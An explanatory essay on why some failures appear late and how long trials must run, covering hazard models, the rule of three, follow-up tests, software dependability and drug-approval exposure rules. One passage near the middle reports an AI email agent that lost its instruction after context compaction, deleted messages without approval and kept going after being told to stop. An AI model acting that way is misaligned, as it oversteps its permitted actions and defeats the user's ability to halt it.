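# How long a trial must run to catch failures that appear late

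## What makes a failure appear late?

A trial is a limited, observed period of use whose result people use to decide whether wider use goes ahead. A drug company tests a new medicine on a limited group of patients before asking a regulator for permission to sell it. A software company runs a new version on a few machines before updating the rest, and AI developers try a new model on a small scale before releasing it to the public. In each case, someone has to decide when they have watched long enough.

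Many failures happen early. Faulty parts, for example, tend to fail in their first weeks. But some harms appear late because they depend on a supply running low or on years of accumulated dose, and others appear only once a system has grown larger than anyone has run it before. A trial that ends before these harms appear will not detect them, though its result is correct for the period it covers.

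### Units, exposure and hazard

A unit is one thing under observation: a patient, a server, or one run of an AI agent (an AI model that acts through tools over many steps with little human direction). Follow-up is how long observers watch each unit. Exposure is the total use they observe across all units, measured in time, doses, requests or steps. Following a hundred patients for ten years gives 1,000 patient-years of exposure, and so does following a thousand patients for one year. But if a drug does no damage until a patient's fourth year of taking it, following patients for only their first year cannot reveal that damage.

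Latency is the time from the start of exposure to when the harm can be detected, which may be well after the harm began. In *Risk Factors for Hydroxychloroquine Retinopathy and Its Subtypes*, Jorge, Melles and colleagues (2024) dated eye damage from a long-term medicine by each patient's first abnormal retinal scan. That scan came an average of 1.6 years after the patient's last normal one, and the damage could have started at any time in between.

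The hazard is the chance that a unit still working now will fail in the next short interval. *Assessing Product Reliability*, part of an engineering handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compares it to a speedometer reading, which applies to one instant and may differ at the next. To estimate it, engineers count the units still working at the start of a month and calculate the share that fail by the end of it. For most products, a plot of the hazard over time is shaped like a bathtub. The hazard starts high and drops over weeks or months as defective units fail, stays roughly level for most of the product's useful life, and climbs again as parts wear out. A late failure is one whose hazard is low early in use and rises later or after some threshold.

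A fuel pump example from the handbook shows how much a short trial can underestimate later failures. The pumps wear with use, and the share that has failed after *t* hours of running is 1 − exp(−(*t*/8,000)^1.5). A typical car runs its pump for 800 hours a year, so about 3% of pumps fail in the first year and about 30% fail within five years. Someone who watched only the first year and assumed the pumps would keep failing at the same rate would predict about 15% by year five, half the true figure.

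### A server that leaks memory

A hypothetical server has 8,000 MB of spare memory. Because of a fault, its program doesn't release some of the memory it uses, so the spare memory shrinks by 20 MB every hour. After 8,000 / 20 = 400 hours, a little under 17 days, none remains and the server crashes.

The engineers who run a 24-hour trial see no errors and normal response times. Yet spare memory has already fallen by 480 MB, or 6% of the reserve, and they could have used the memory gauge to estimate roughly when the server would crash. This method has its own conditions, which are covered later with short trials. If the engineers count only crashes, extra machines do not help, because each server's hazard stays at zero for more than two weeks, after which a crash is almost certain. A thousand of these servers running for 24 hours add up to 24,000 server-hours without a failure, while one server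 left alone crashes after 400 hours, a sixtieth of that total.

Real leaks are messier but follow the same pattern. *Detection and Root Cause Analysis of Memory-Related Software Aging Defects* (Langner and Andrzejak, 2013) reports that memory defects have a "long incubation time" and are usually found in production. For *Software Aging in LLM-Generated Applications* (2026), Santos, Vitagliano and colleagues had language models write four small web services in three programming languages each, discarded any version that failed its functional tests, and ran the twelve that passed under steady load for 48 hours. Memory use rose significantly in eleven of them. The fastest rise, in an image converter, was about 4.4 MB an hour, which would use up the invented server's reserve in about 75 days.

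That is limited evidence of leaks, because Santos and colleagues measured memory for the whole machine and could not attribute the growth to the application. Programs written by people also showed similar trends. Memory use can climb for two days while a program fills its caches, then level off. The experiment does show that passing the functional tests did little to predict how a service would behave on its second day.

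### Four reasons for lateness

The leaking server fails late because **a reserve runs out**. The reserve can be disk space, money, or the room left in a counter. A US Federal Aviation Administration order in the Federal Register (2015) describes a fault, found in laboratory testing, in the Boeing 787's generator control units. Each unit contains a software counter that overflows after 248 days of continuous power, which puts the unit into a failsafe mode. (The order does not describe the counter's design, but a signed 32-bit counter that ticks a hundred times a second fills up in almost exactly that time.) If the four main units started up together, their counters overflow together, so having four units gives no protection and the aircraft loses all its alternating-current power, whatever the phase of flight. A 200-day trial would have missed the fault however many aircraft it included, because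 no counter would have overflowed yet. The remedy is to follow individual units for longer, without interruption, until the reserve would be gone.

In other cases, **harm builds with duration**. Hydroxychloroquine, a standard drug for the autoimmune disease lupus, can damage the retina. Almeida-Brasil, Hanly and colleagues (2022, *Retinal toxicity in a multinational inception cohort of patients with systemic lupus*) followed 1,460 patients for an average of 7.4 years and confirmed 11 cases, about one per 1,000 patient-years. The earliest came after four years on the drug. If the risk had been constant, five or six cases should have appeared in the first four years, which account for up to 5,800 of the study's patient-years. None did, and chance alone would produce that result well under 1% of the time. Late detection may explain some of the delay, since the cases came from doctors' yearly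 records and eye scans became more sensitive during the study. But Jorge and colleagues also cite a risk that is rare in the first five years and reaches 8.6% after fifteen.

A trial to detect this kind of harm needs long follow-up. It also needs enough people still taking the drug at the end, which is hard to achieve. Almeida-Brasil and colleagues had only 61 patients left in their risk curves beyond ten years, when the danger seems to grow.

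Machines can accumulate harm too. The Patriot, an American air-defence system, kept time by counting tenths of a second from the moment it started. Its computer lost a little precision each time it converted that count into the form it needed for predicting where a missile would appear next, and the loss grew in proportion to the hours since start-up. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report from the audit office of the US Congress, gives the resulting error in where the radar looked:

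| Hours of continuous running | Error in the clock (seconds) | Shift in the radar's search area (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours of continuous running, the target lay outside the search area. On 25 February 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia had been running for over 100 hours when it failed to track an incoming Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. Two weeks earlier, the Army had received Israeli data showing the drift at 8 hours, but officials assumed that other users did not run their systems for that long. They prepared a software fix, and four days before the attack they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how many hours that meant. The fix reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

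Sometimes a failure appears late because **the system grows past a limit**, even though no unit has aged. Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), sells Kinesis, a service for processing streams of data. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon Kinesis Event in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* (2020), each server in the layer that received requests kept one thread, a separate strand of work for the operating system, for every other server in that layer, so adding a server added a thread to all the others. In November 2020, engineers made a fairly small addition that pushed every server in the fleet over its operating system's thread limit. Errors began about an hour and a half after the addition was complete, and full service did not return until late that night.

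Another year of watching the fleet at its old size would not have revealed the problem, and neither would a trial of one new server in a small test fleet, however long it ran. Catching this kind of failure requires a test at or beyond the size the system will reach. The alternative is to stop the system from outgrowing its tests. AWS partly chose this approach and set out to split the fleet into separate cells, each small enough to stay within a "previously tested and operated range".

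Then there are failures that only look late. They are **merely rare**, and could have happened on day one. DynamoDB, a database service, relies on automatic programs to keep its internet address records up to date. One program writes plans for those records, and three independent copies of a second program apply them. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* reconstructs what happened on the night of 19 October 2025:

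1. One copy ran unusually slowly. It had checked at the outset that its plan was newer than the last one, but by the time it applied the plan that check was out of date.
2. Another copy had meanwhile applied a much newer plan and started deleting old ones.
3. The slow copy overwrote the new plan with its old one.
4. The clean-up then deleted that old plan, which left the service without any address.

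The outage needed an "unlikely interaction" of timings. Nothing had filled up or worn out, so the odds were presumably much the same on any night when one copy ran slowly.

Testers can catch a failure like that by running more systems or by running them for longer. A thousand systems watched for a day are as useful as one system watched for a thousand days, so adding units is usually quicker. But the total running time needed can be very large. NIST gives the example of memory chips, which fail at a rate of a few parts per million per thousand hours, so an affordable test will produce few failures or none. The number of units needed for a given rate can be calculated, as shown next. Testers can also make the test more thorough without making it larger, by delaying one program on purpose and checking whether the others cope.

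Rare failures and late ones are easy to confuse because the first report of either may arrive months after launch. Sorting failures by the age of the unit that failed can help separate them. Rare failures occur at every age, in proportion to the exposure at that age, whereas failures with a rising hazard are concentrated among older units, as the hydroxychloroquine cases were. This method needs a fair number of failures, so it could not be used on a single outage like DynamoDB's, where the engineers had to find the mechanism instead.

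The reasons also combine. During the Kinesis outage, Lambda, an AWS service that runs customers' programs, could not send its routine measurements and stored them locally instead. After about an hour, the backlog was reducing the free memory on the machines that ran those programs. A limit on growth in Kinesis had therefore led to a shrinking reserve in Lambda, and a rehearsal with a ten-minute outage would probably have missed the memory problem.

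### A trial runs on several clocks

People usually state the length of a trial in days or months, but a failure may depend on something other than calendar time. The fuel pumps age by hours of running, so a workshop that runs them day and night can put five years of ordinary driving on them in under six months. For hydroxychloroquine, the relevant measure is time on the drug, which Almeida-Brasil and colleagues used as the time axis of their analysis. Even time on the drug may be too crude a measure, since dose also matters. Among the long-term users whom Jorge and colleagues studied, the risk at fifteen years was 2% for those taking up to 5 mg per kilogram of body weight a day, and 14% for those taking more than 6 mg.

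Some faults build up only while a system is running, and a restart sets them back to zero. Switching a Patriot off and on took 60 to 90 seconds and cleared the whole timing error. The order on the Boeing 787 requires airlines to switch off the aircraft's power at least every 120 days, so a plane can fly for decades without its counter getting halfway to its limit. Regular restarts are a sound way to prevent such failures, but they also hide them from anyone who treats years of service as a test. If engineers restart the leaking server every Sunday, it never loses more than 3,360 MB, and a trial could run for a year without a crash. If they then skip the restarts over a three-week holiday, the server crashes on day 17.

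The amount of work the server does matters too. If it leaks 1 MB for every thousand requests it handles, it crashes after 8 million requests. At 20,000 requests an hour, that takes the same 400 hours. At 2,000 requests an hour, it takes more than five months, so a three-month trial would cover only about half the requests needed to reach the crash.

Some failures also appear late because they occur only once a system reaches a certain scale. Kinesis had run for a long time at sizes below its thread limit but never above it. AI agents have a similar limit, because a model can process only so much text at once. When a run exceeds that limit, the software around the model compresses the earlier text, a step known as compaction, and details can be lost. In early 2026 Summer Yue, an alignment researcher at Meta, was using an agent called OpenClaw to sort her email, with the instruction to suggest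 deletions and wait for her approval. This had worked for weeks on a small "toy" inbox, she said in a reply that appears in The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. Her real inbox was far bigger, and in a post that the programmer Simon Willison copied to his blog, she wrote that its size had triggered compaction and that the agent had lost her original instruction. It began deleting messages and continued after she told it to stop. By her own account, quoted in Fortune (2026), she could not halt it from her phone and had to run to her computer. Although her trial had lasted weeks, another month on the toy inbox would most likely have gone just as well.

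## How many units must be watched, and for how long?

A trial without failures does not show that the failure rate is zero. A surgeon who performs 100 operations will probably never see a complication whose true risk is one in a thousand, but also has a 13% chance of never seeing one whose risk is 2%. How high the risk could still be after a trial without failures depends on the number of units and, if the hazard changes with age, on how long observers follow each one.

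### The rule of three

Suppose that every unit has the same chance *p* of failing during the trial, and that the units fail independently of one another. Each gets through with probability 1 − *p*, so all *n* of them get through with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the highest risk that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

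*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small. If the true risk were above 3/*n*, more than 95% of trials of *n* units would have at least one failure, so statisticians call 3/*n* a 95% upper bound. For the surgeon, the bound is 3%. Hanley and Lippman-Hand published the rule in 1983 in a medical article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to remember the rule whenever they read of a complication rate of zero. They recommended it for *n* above 30. At *n* = 30, the shortcut gives 10% and the exact formula gives 9.5%.

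Planners can use the same calculation to decide how many units to enrol. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects one unit in 1,000, they need about 3,000 units. For a 99% chance, they need about 4,600.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining bounds of this kind compounds their pessimism. Suppose testers run each of ten parts 300 times without a failure. The bound for each part is 1%, and adding the ten bounds gives 10% for a machine that needs all ten parts. But that total assumes every part fails 1% of the time, in which case each of the ten failure-free results was a 1-in-20 fluke. If the testers treat all 3,000 runs as one body of evidence, the bound for the whole machine is about 1%.

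So far *p* has been the risk during the trial, whatever the trial's length. To turn it into a rate that also holds afterwards, people divide 3 by the total exposure, so 1,000 patient-years without a case would mean at most 3 cases per 1,000 patient-years. This assumes a constant hazard. In the hydroxychloroquine study, an analyst who stopped after four years, before any eye damage had appeared, would have calculated an upper bound of about 0.5 cases per 1,000 patient-years. Over the rest of the study the rate was about 2 cases per 1,000 patient-years, four times that bound.

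### Trading units for time

Engineers often describe a changing hazard with a formula named after the Swedish engineer Waloddi Weibull. It gives the cumulative hazard *H*(*t*), which is the hazard added up from the start of use to time *t*:

*H*(*t*) = (*t*/λ)^*k*

While *H* is small, it nearly equals the share of units that have failed by time *t* (the exact share is 1 − e^−*H*). λ sets the time scale, and *k* determines how the hazard changes with age. When *k* is 1, the hazard is constant, and doubling the time doubles *H*. When *k* is below 1, the hazard falls as units age, as it does when defective ones fail early. When *k* is above 1, the hazard rises, and at *k* = 3 doubling the time multiplies *H* by eight. The fuel pumps in the last section follow this formula with λ = 8,000 hours and *k* = 1.5. A product with a bathtub-shaped hazard needs a different *k* for each part of its life.

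Take a product for which *H* is 3% at 12 months, and a team that can afford 1,200 unit-months of testing. The team can watch 100 units for a year, 1,200 units for a month, or something in between. If each unit runs for *t* months, the number of failures to expect is 3 × (*t*/12)^(*k* − 1):

| Trial | *k* = 0.6 | *k* = 1 | *k* = 1.5 | *k* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 units for 12 months | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
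| 200 units for 6 months | 4.0 | 3 | 2.1 | 0.75 |
| 400 units for 3 months | 5.2 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.19 |
| 1,200 units for 1 month | 8.1 | 3 | 0.87 | 0.02 |

The team can make up for a shorter trial by watching proportionally more units only in the column for *k* = 1. If the hazard falls over time, watching 1,200 units for one month catches more failures, about 8 instead of 3, but overstates the yearly failure rate. Extrapolating from that month gives 8% a year, when the true figure is 3%.

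If the hazard rises steeply, with *k* = 3, the one-month trial has a 2% chance of producing any failures. The team would need 172,800 units to expect three failures within a month. A trial that is *m* times shorter needs *m*^*k* times as many units to expect the same number of failures. The one-month trial would almost certainly produce no failures, and projecting that result forward would be misleading. If none of 1,200 units fails, the rule of three gives a failure rate of at most 0.25% a month. That limit is correct for the first month, but the hazard reaches about 0.7% a month by the twelfth month and nearly 3% by the twenty-fourth.

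The team has to choose how many units to run, and for how long, before it knows *k*, and three failures are too few to estimate *k* well afterwards. Knowledge of the failure mechanism helps, as do records from older versions. (A later section covers early efforts to estimate how the hazard changes during AI agents' runs.) Without either, the team can hedge by running 50 units for the full year and 600 for one month, which uses the same 1,200 unit-months. It should then expect 5.6 failures if *k* is 0.6, 3 if *k* is 1, and 1.5 if *k* is 3. If *k* is 3, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 78%, compared with 2% for the one-month trial.

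### Fixed delays

An enormous number of units can in principle make up for a short trial when the hazard rises steeply, but not when failures occur only after a fixed delay. For example, a million copies of the leaking server would all still be running at hour 399.

Failures appear after exactly the same delay mainly in identical machines, whereas the delay before a drug harms someone varies from person to person. Adding patients to a drug trial therefore helps somewhat, because a larger group is more likely to include someone whom the drug harms unusually quickly, but only if the trial runs long enough for that harm to appear.

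Planners therefore have to settle the length of the trial first, and the number of units matters only once follow-up extends past the delay. The relevant number is then how many units remain under observation. If all 61 patients left in the hydroxychloroquine study after ten years had gone through the next year without harm, the risk in that year could still have been as high as about 5%, by the rule of three.

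### Tests for sufficient follow-up

Once some units in a trial have failed, those failures can help predict whether more will follow. Medical statisticians plot them on a Kaplan–Meier curve, which shows the share of patients still free of an event, such as a relapse. The curve starts at 100% and steps down at each event, by the fraction of patients still under observation who suffered it. Patients whose follow-up ends early leave the count without lowering the curve. If some patients are permanently cured, the curve eventually flattens, but it also looks flat for a while when the next relapse hasn't happened yet.

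In the 1990s, Maller and Zhou devised a test to tell these cases apart. It measures the gap between the last event and the end of the longest follow-up, then counts the events, *N*, in an equally long period ending at the last event. If events were still occurring at the earlier rate, about *N* more would be expected in the gap, and the chance of seeing none would be roughly e^−*N*. For *n* patients, the test uses the formula (1 − *N*/*n*)^*n*. Three events bring the probability down to about 5%, so this is the rule of three again, applied to a period of time.

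The test is too easy to pass. Maller and Zhou noticed that it could accept inadequate follow-up as sufficient more often than its nominal error rate allows, and Xie, Escobar-Bach and Van Keilegom (2023), in *Testing for sufficient follow-up in censored survival data by using extremes*, found the same problem in a 1996 version, especially as follow-up grew longer. Yuen and Musta (2024), in *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction*, took data on 1,233 American breast cancer patients diagnosed in 1992 and recalculated the tests as though the study had stopped earlier. With a cut-off at 320 months, nearly 27 years, the original test accepts the follow-up as sufficient, but the full data include a death from breast cancer in month 341.

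Maller and Zhou defined follow-up as sufficient only if no event could happen after it, which a cancer study can hardly ever establish. Yuen and Musta set a more modest target, accepting follow-up if fewer than, say, 1% of the patients who will ever have the event are still to have it. They assume that all events happen before some final date and that events never become more frequent as time passes. If more than 1% of the events were still to come when the study ended, events would then have to be arriving at least as fast as if that last 1% were spread evenly up to the final date. If events are clearly arriving more slowly than this, the follow-up was long enough.

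The final date, after which analysts assume deaths from the disease stop, has to come from medical knowledge, and the choice can change the result. The 1,233 patients had up to 29 years of follow-up, which was insufficient at the 1% tolerance. At a tolerance of 2.5%, it was sufficient if the analysts assumed that deaths from the disease stop after 30 years, but insufficient if they assumed 40. The data could not show which assumption was right, because no patient had been followed for that long. A single curve for all patients can also obscure a group whose deaths come later, so *Testing for sufficient follow-up in cure models with categorical covariates* (Yuen, Musta and Van Keilegom, 2025) extended the method to test each category of patients separately.

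Another approach fits a formula to the curve and uses it to estimate how much longer to wait. Silva-Resende, Alvares and colleagues (2026), in *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time*, applied it to 30,743 prostate cancer patients with at most 6.9 years of follow-up. At the end of the data, 82.6% had not died of the disease, but the fitted Weibull curve levelled off at 76.9%, a larger gap than chance would easily explain. The study would need about two more years of follow-up to come within five percentage points of the final level, and about 20 more to miss only 0.5% of the eventual deaths. These estimates are reasonably consistent with long prostate cancer studies, in which outcomes were still changing after two decades. But the 20-year estimate extrapolates to about four times the length of the data, and Silva-Resende and colleagues caution that the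 results would be wrong if the chosen curve were wrong.

They also assume that follow-up is sufficient unless the data show otherwise, so a small trial can pass for lack of data. When there is doubt, Yuen and Musta recommend assuming that follow-up is insufficient, because wrongly believing it was long enough does more harm than wrongly extending it. This seems the better default for a trial that decides on wider use.

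None of these tests can exclude a failure that begins after the data end. If two drugs have identical results for ten years and one starts to damage the liver in year twelve, any calculation on the ten-year data gives the same answer for both. The tests rely on the assumption that the future continues the tail of the curve, either along a fitted formula or with events becoming no more frequent, and a new cause of failure breaks that assumption. They also require some failures in the data, so they would have been useless for a trial of the Boeing 787's counters that ended before the first overflow.

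### Very low failure rates

Even when the hazard is constant, a trial can need more hours of exposure than anyone can provide. Civil aviation has long set a target of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours for critical equipment. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years from just one of an aircraft's many critical systems. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets the target takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of operation for one copy.

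In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a slightly different requirement: a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. Testers running a single copy should expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, but such systems cost so much that testers could rarely afford more than ten. If the failure rate changed during the flight, they would need still more testing to estimate it separately for each stage.

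Littlewood and Strigini found that, for an observer with no prior knowledge of a system, a system that has run for *t*₀ hours without failure has a *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*) chance of running for another *t*. After 1,000 failure-free hours, it has a 91% chance of running for another 100, a 50% chance of another 1,000 and a 9% chance of another 10,000. For even odds of a billion failure-free hours, the observer must first watch a billion. Someone who tests a system for a thousand hours and wants to claim it will run for a million must more or less have believed that before the test began.

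Fixing faults as they appear improves the software, but more and more slowly, because the frequent faults show up first and the rare ones remain. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

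Butler and Finelli allowed one exception to their result, for systems that act rarely and that testers can exercise quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing time falls from a million years to 16 months. A flight controller gains nothing from this because it handles ten or more inputs a second. Later work has mostly looked for other ways around the result. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that software reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case, but conceded that this was unlikely to be practical in all cases.

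Kalra and Paddock of the research institute RAND calculated that self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that they are about as safe as human drivers, who cause roughly one fatality per 100 million miles (cited in slides by Strigini, 2021). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Ten thousand cars would need about six weeks, but running a fleet that large would be closer to full deployment than to a trial.

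One response is to count the evidence that exists before the driving starts, such as design reviews and the record of earlier models. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing (2020)* shows that an assessor can draw useful conclusions from limited prior knowledge by assuming the worst case that fits it. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing (2019)* finds that this gives enough confidence when requirements are "not so extreme", but that the highest levels still need very strong prior evidence. Such evidence may itself be wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, point to the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant, both of which had been through safety assessments. Strigini (2025) gives a numerical example in a set of slides. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a system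 fails once in 10 million missions, but sees a 10% chance that it fails once in 100. The overall risk is then about one in 1,000, nearly all of it from the chance that the assessment is mistaken.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back after two decades and thought their basic message still held. Cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but the main doubt had shifted to whether the simulation and the program that checks the answers were correct. They also rejected the fixed numerical limit that other writers had attributed to them, because what a team can show depends on the system and the evidence available. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) pursue a more modest goal. They propose starting at a scale where the risk is acceptable and letting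 safe operation justify each extension.

### Units that share a cause of failure

The calculations above multiply the chances for separate units, which is valid only if the units fail independently. Suppose 1,200 servers stand in 12 data centres, 100 in each, and none fails during a trial. For faults that strike one machine at a time, the upper bound is 3/1,200, or 0.25%. For faults that take down a whole centre, such as a power failure, the trial contains only 12 units, and the exact formula gives an upper bound of 22%. Adding machines to the same 12 centres lowers only the first bound. If all the servers run the same program and start on the same day, they count as one unit for a fault like the Boeing counter.

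Units in the same group are often only partly linked. Analysts estimating a failure rate from such units divide the number of units by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation between two units in the same group. With groups of 100 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 10.9, so 1,200 servers give about as precise an estimate as 110 independent ones. The formula is only a rough guide for a trial with no failures, because the true loss of precision depends on how the failures cluster.

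Engineers once hoped to make software failures independent by having separate teams write the same program. If three teams do this and the system follows the majority, it fails only when at least two versions are wrong together. Butler and Finelli give an example in which each version runs once a second and fails once in a million executions. If the versions fail independently, the system's chance of failing is about one in 100 million per hour. If they don't, it could be as high as about one in 100 per hour. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared errors than independence would predict. Part of the reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard to handle, so a team is more likely to get an input wrong if another team did.

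Timing can also be a shared cause, because units tested over the same few weeks may all meet the same seasonal conditions. The 10,000 cars that covered 275 million miles in six weeks might not have met any ice. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes (2026)* treats autumn and winter driving as a different environment from spring and summer driving, even on the same roads. An assessor can apply a clean record from one season to another only to the extent that there is reason to believe the new season is no more dangerous.

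Tests can share a flaw too, and then more of them may not help. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, modelled an assessor who suspects that the results are linked, perhaps because the test cases are too easy or the checking program misses failures. As clean results accumulate, the assessor's justified confidence first rises and then falls, because faulty tests would also produce an endless run of successes. If the software might be perfect, confidence instead levels off at roughly θ/(θ + φ), where θ is the prior belief that the software has no faults and φ is the suspicion that the results are linked. With θ at 70% and φ at, say, 10%, no number of clean tests can justify more than about 88% confidence. In some of the paper's scenarios, a few failures among many successes support more confidence than none, because they show that the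 tests can fail.

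## How long are drugs tested before approval?

In 1994, drug regulators from Europe, Japan and the United States agreed on how many patients should take a new long-term medicine before approval, and for how long. They worked with drug companies in a body now called the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which named the guideline ICH E1. It covers drugs that patients take for more than six months, continuously or on and off, for conditions that do not threaten their lives (European Medicines Agency, *Population Exposure*, 1995). The agency's *ICH E1 Population exposure* page still lists it as the version in effect.

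| Length of treatment | Number of people | Highest risk compatible with seeing no cases |
|---|---|---|
| Any, including short courses | about 1,500 | 0.2% |
| Six months | 300 to 600 | 1% to 0.5% |
| One year | 100 | 3% |

The last column applies the rule of three. The groups overlap, so a patient who takes the drug for a year counts in all three rows.

### The reasoning behind E1

The drafters expected a company to measure fairly well any side effect that affects about 1% of patients within three months, but not effects rarer than one in 1,000. They gave no calculation for the total of 1,500, but it is consistent with both expectations. Among 1,500 people, a 1% side effect would produce about 15 cases, enough for a rough estimate of its rate. A one-in-1,000 effect would typically produce one or two, with a 22% chance of none. Japan accepted as few as 500 people because it required companies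 to keep monitoring a drug after it went on sale.

Patients in the six-month group are followed that long because most side effects are expected to first occur within three to six months, according to the US Food and Drug Administration's version of the *Guideline on Extent of Population Exposure Required to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995). The group is meant to be large enough to show whether common side effects become more or less frequent over that time, and to reveal delayed ones that affect between 0.5% and 5% of patients. The 0.5% figure matches the rule-of-three limit for 600 patients.

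A group of 100 patients takes the drug for a year because some harms may grow with time or begin only after six months. If none of them has a serious side effect, the true one-year risk is probably no higher than 3%. But a drug with a 3% risk could still seriously harm 30,000 of every million people who took it for a year. And if a side effect occurs in 1% of patients, always in the second half of the year, there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 will have it.

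E1 describes the number of patients to follow for a year as "to a large extent a judgement", based on the chance of detecting a given risk and on what was practical. It also calls the evidence on how side effects depend on the length of treatment incomplete, and asks for more research. It gives no argument for stopping at twelve months instead of twenty-four. A drug that causes harm as slowly as hydroxychloroquine would easily pass E1's one-year test.

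Another weakness of long studies, according to the guideline, is that they often have no comparison group that goes without the drug over the same period. If a patient in such a study has a heart attack in month ten, the investigators cannot easily tell whether the drug caused it.

E1 allows for exceptions. A company needs more patients, longer treatment or both if animal studies, experience with related drugs or the way the body handles the drug give reason to expect late harm. It also needs more data to measure a specific rare danger, to justify a drug whose benefit is small or uncertain, or to detect an increase in an illness that many patients would get anyway. Fewer patients may be enough when a disease is uncommon. The exception for late harm is sensible, but it helps only when someone already suspects a problem, and the standard otherwise remains one year.

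Under the E1 guideline, companies can usually apply for approval with six months of data. They must supply the one-year results before approval in the United States and Japan, but can do so afterwards in Europe. The FDA stated in its 1995 notice that the guideline does not bind the agency.

### How many patients companies study

To see how closely practice matches the guideline, Duijnhoven, Straus and colleagues reviewed the public assessment reports for 200 new medicines that the European Union approved between 2000 and 2010 (*Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines*, 2013). The median number of people studied was 1,708 for the 161 standard medicines and 438 for the 39 orphan medicines, which treat rare diseases. The median for standard medicines was not much higher than the 1,480 that a British study found for successful applications from the late 1980s.

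Of the 84 medicines for long-term use, 69 (82%) met the six-month standard, which Duijnhoven and colleagues took to be 300 patients for six months and at least 1,000 people overall. Sixty-seven (80%) met the one-year standard. Of the 17 that fell short of the one-year standard, ten had no usable one-year figure in their reports, and three had enough year-long patients but fewer than 1,000 people in total. Only four had reports showing that fewer than 100 patients had taken the drug for a year.

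Most companies, then, do what E1 asks. Duijnhoven and colleagues objected to the standard and proposed that 1,000 to 1,500 patients take a long-term medicine for the longer periods. If none of them was seriously harmed in a year, the upper limit on the one-year risk would fall from 3% to between 0.2% and 0.3%. Only 25 of the 84 medicines had more than 1,000 patients treated for a year. Companies choose the size and length of their trials mainly to prove that a drug works, and rarely run them longer than that requires.

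Even 1,500 patients would be too few to detect a modest rise in a common illness. Duijnhoven and colleagues calculate that if a drug doubles the risk of an illness that normally strikes one person in 1,000, a trial needs about 23,500 patients on the drug and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The rule of three gives far smaller numbers because it covers only the chance of seeing at least one case, and one case of an ordinary illness doesn't show that the drug caused it. Duijnhoven and colleagues accepted that trials this large would delay new medicines longer than patients and doctors would tolerate, and looked to studies after approval instead.

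### What happens after approval

HealthDay's *Postmarket Safety Events for 32 Percent of Novel Therapeutics* (2017) summarises a study by Nicholas Downing and colleagues of all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Downing's team followed the drugs' records until February 2017, for a median of 11.7 years. They counted three kinds of safety event: withdrawal for safety reasons, a new boxed warning (the most prominent warning on a US drug label), and an FDA safety communication to doctors and the public. The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, reported 3 withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings and 59 communications, which affected 71 of the drugs, or 32%. For those 71 drugs, the first event came a median of 4.2 years after approval.

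Downing measured the time from a drug's approval to the FDA's action, whereas each patient's exposure starts with the first dose. The figure therefore doesn't show that harms take about four years to develop, or that a four-year trial would have caught half of them. For example, an invented drug might damage the liver of one patient in 10,000 during the first week of use. If 10,000 people start taking it each year, about one case occurs a year. If doctors and regulators need four cases to recognise a pattern, the FDA will act after about four years, even though the damage appears within a week of the first dose. A four-year trial of 1,500 patients would have a 14% chance of including a case, the same as a one-week trial of the same size.

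The median can also understate how late harms appear. It leaves out drugs that had no event by 2017, some of which may have had one since. An older study, cited in *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, found that half of new boxed warnings came within seven years of a drug's introduction. It estimated a 20% chance that a drug would receive such a warning or leave the market over 25 years.

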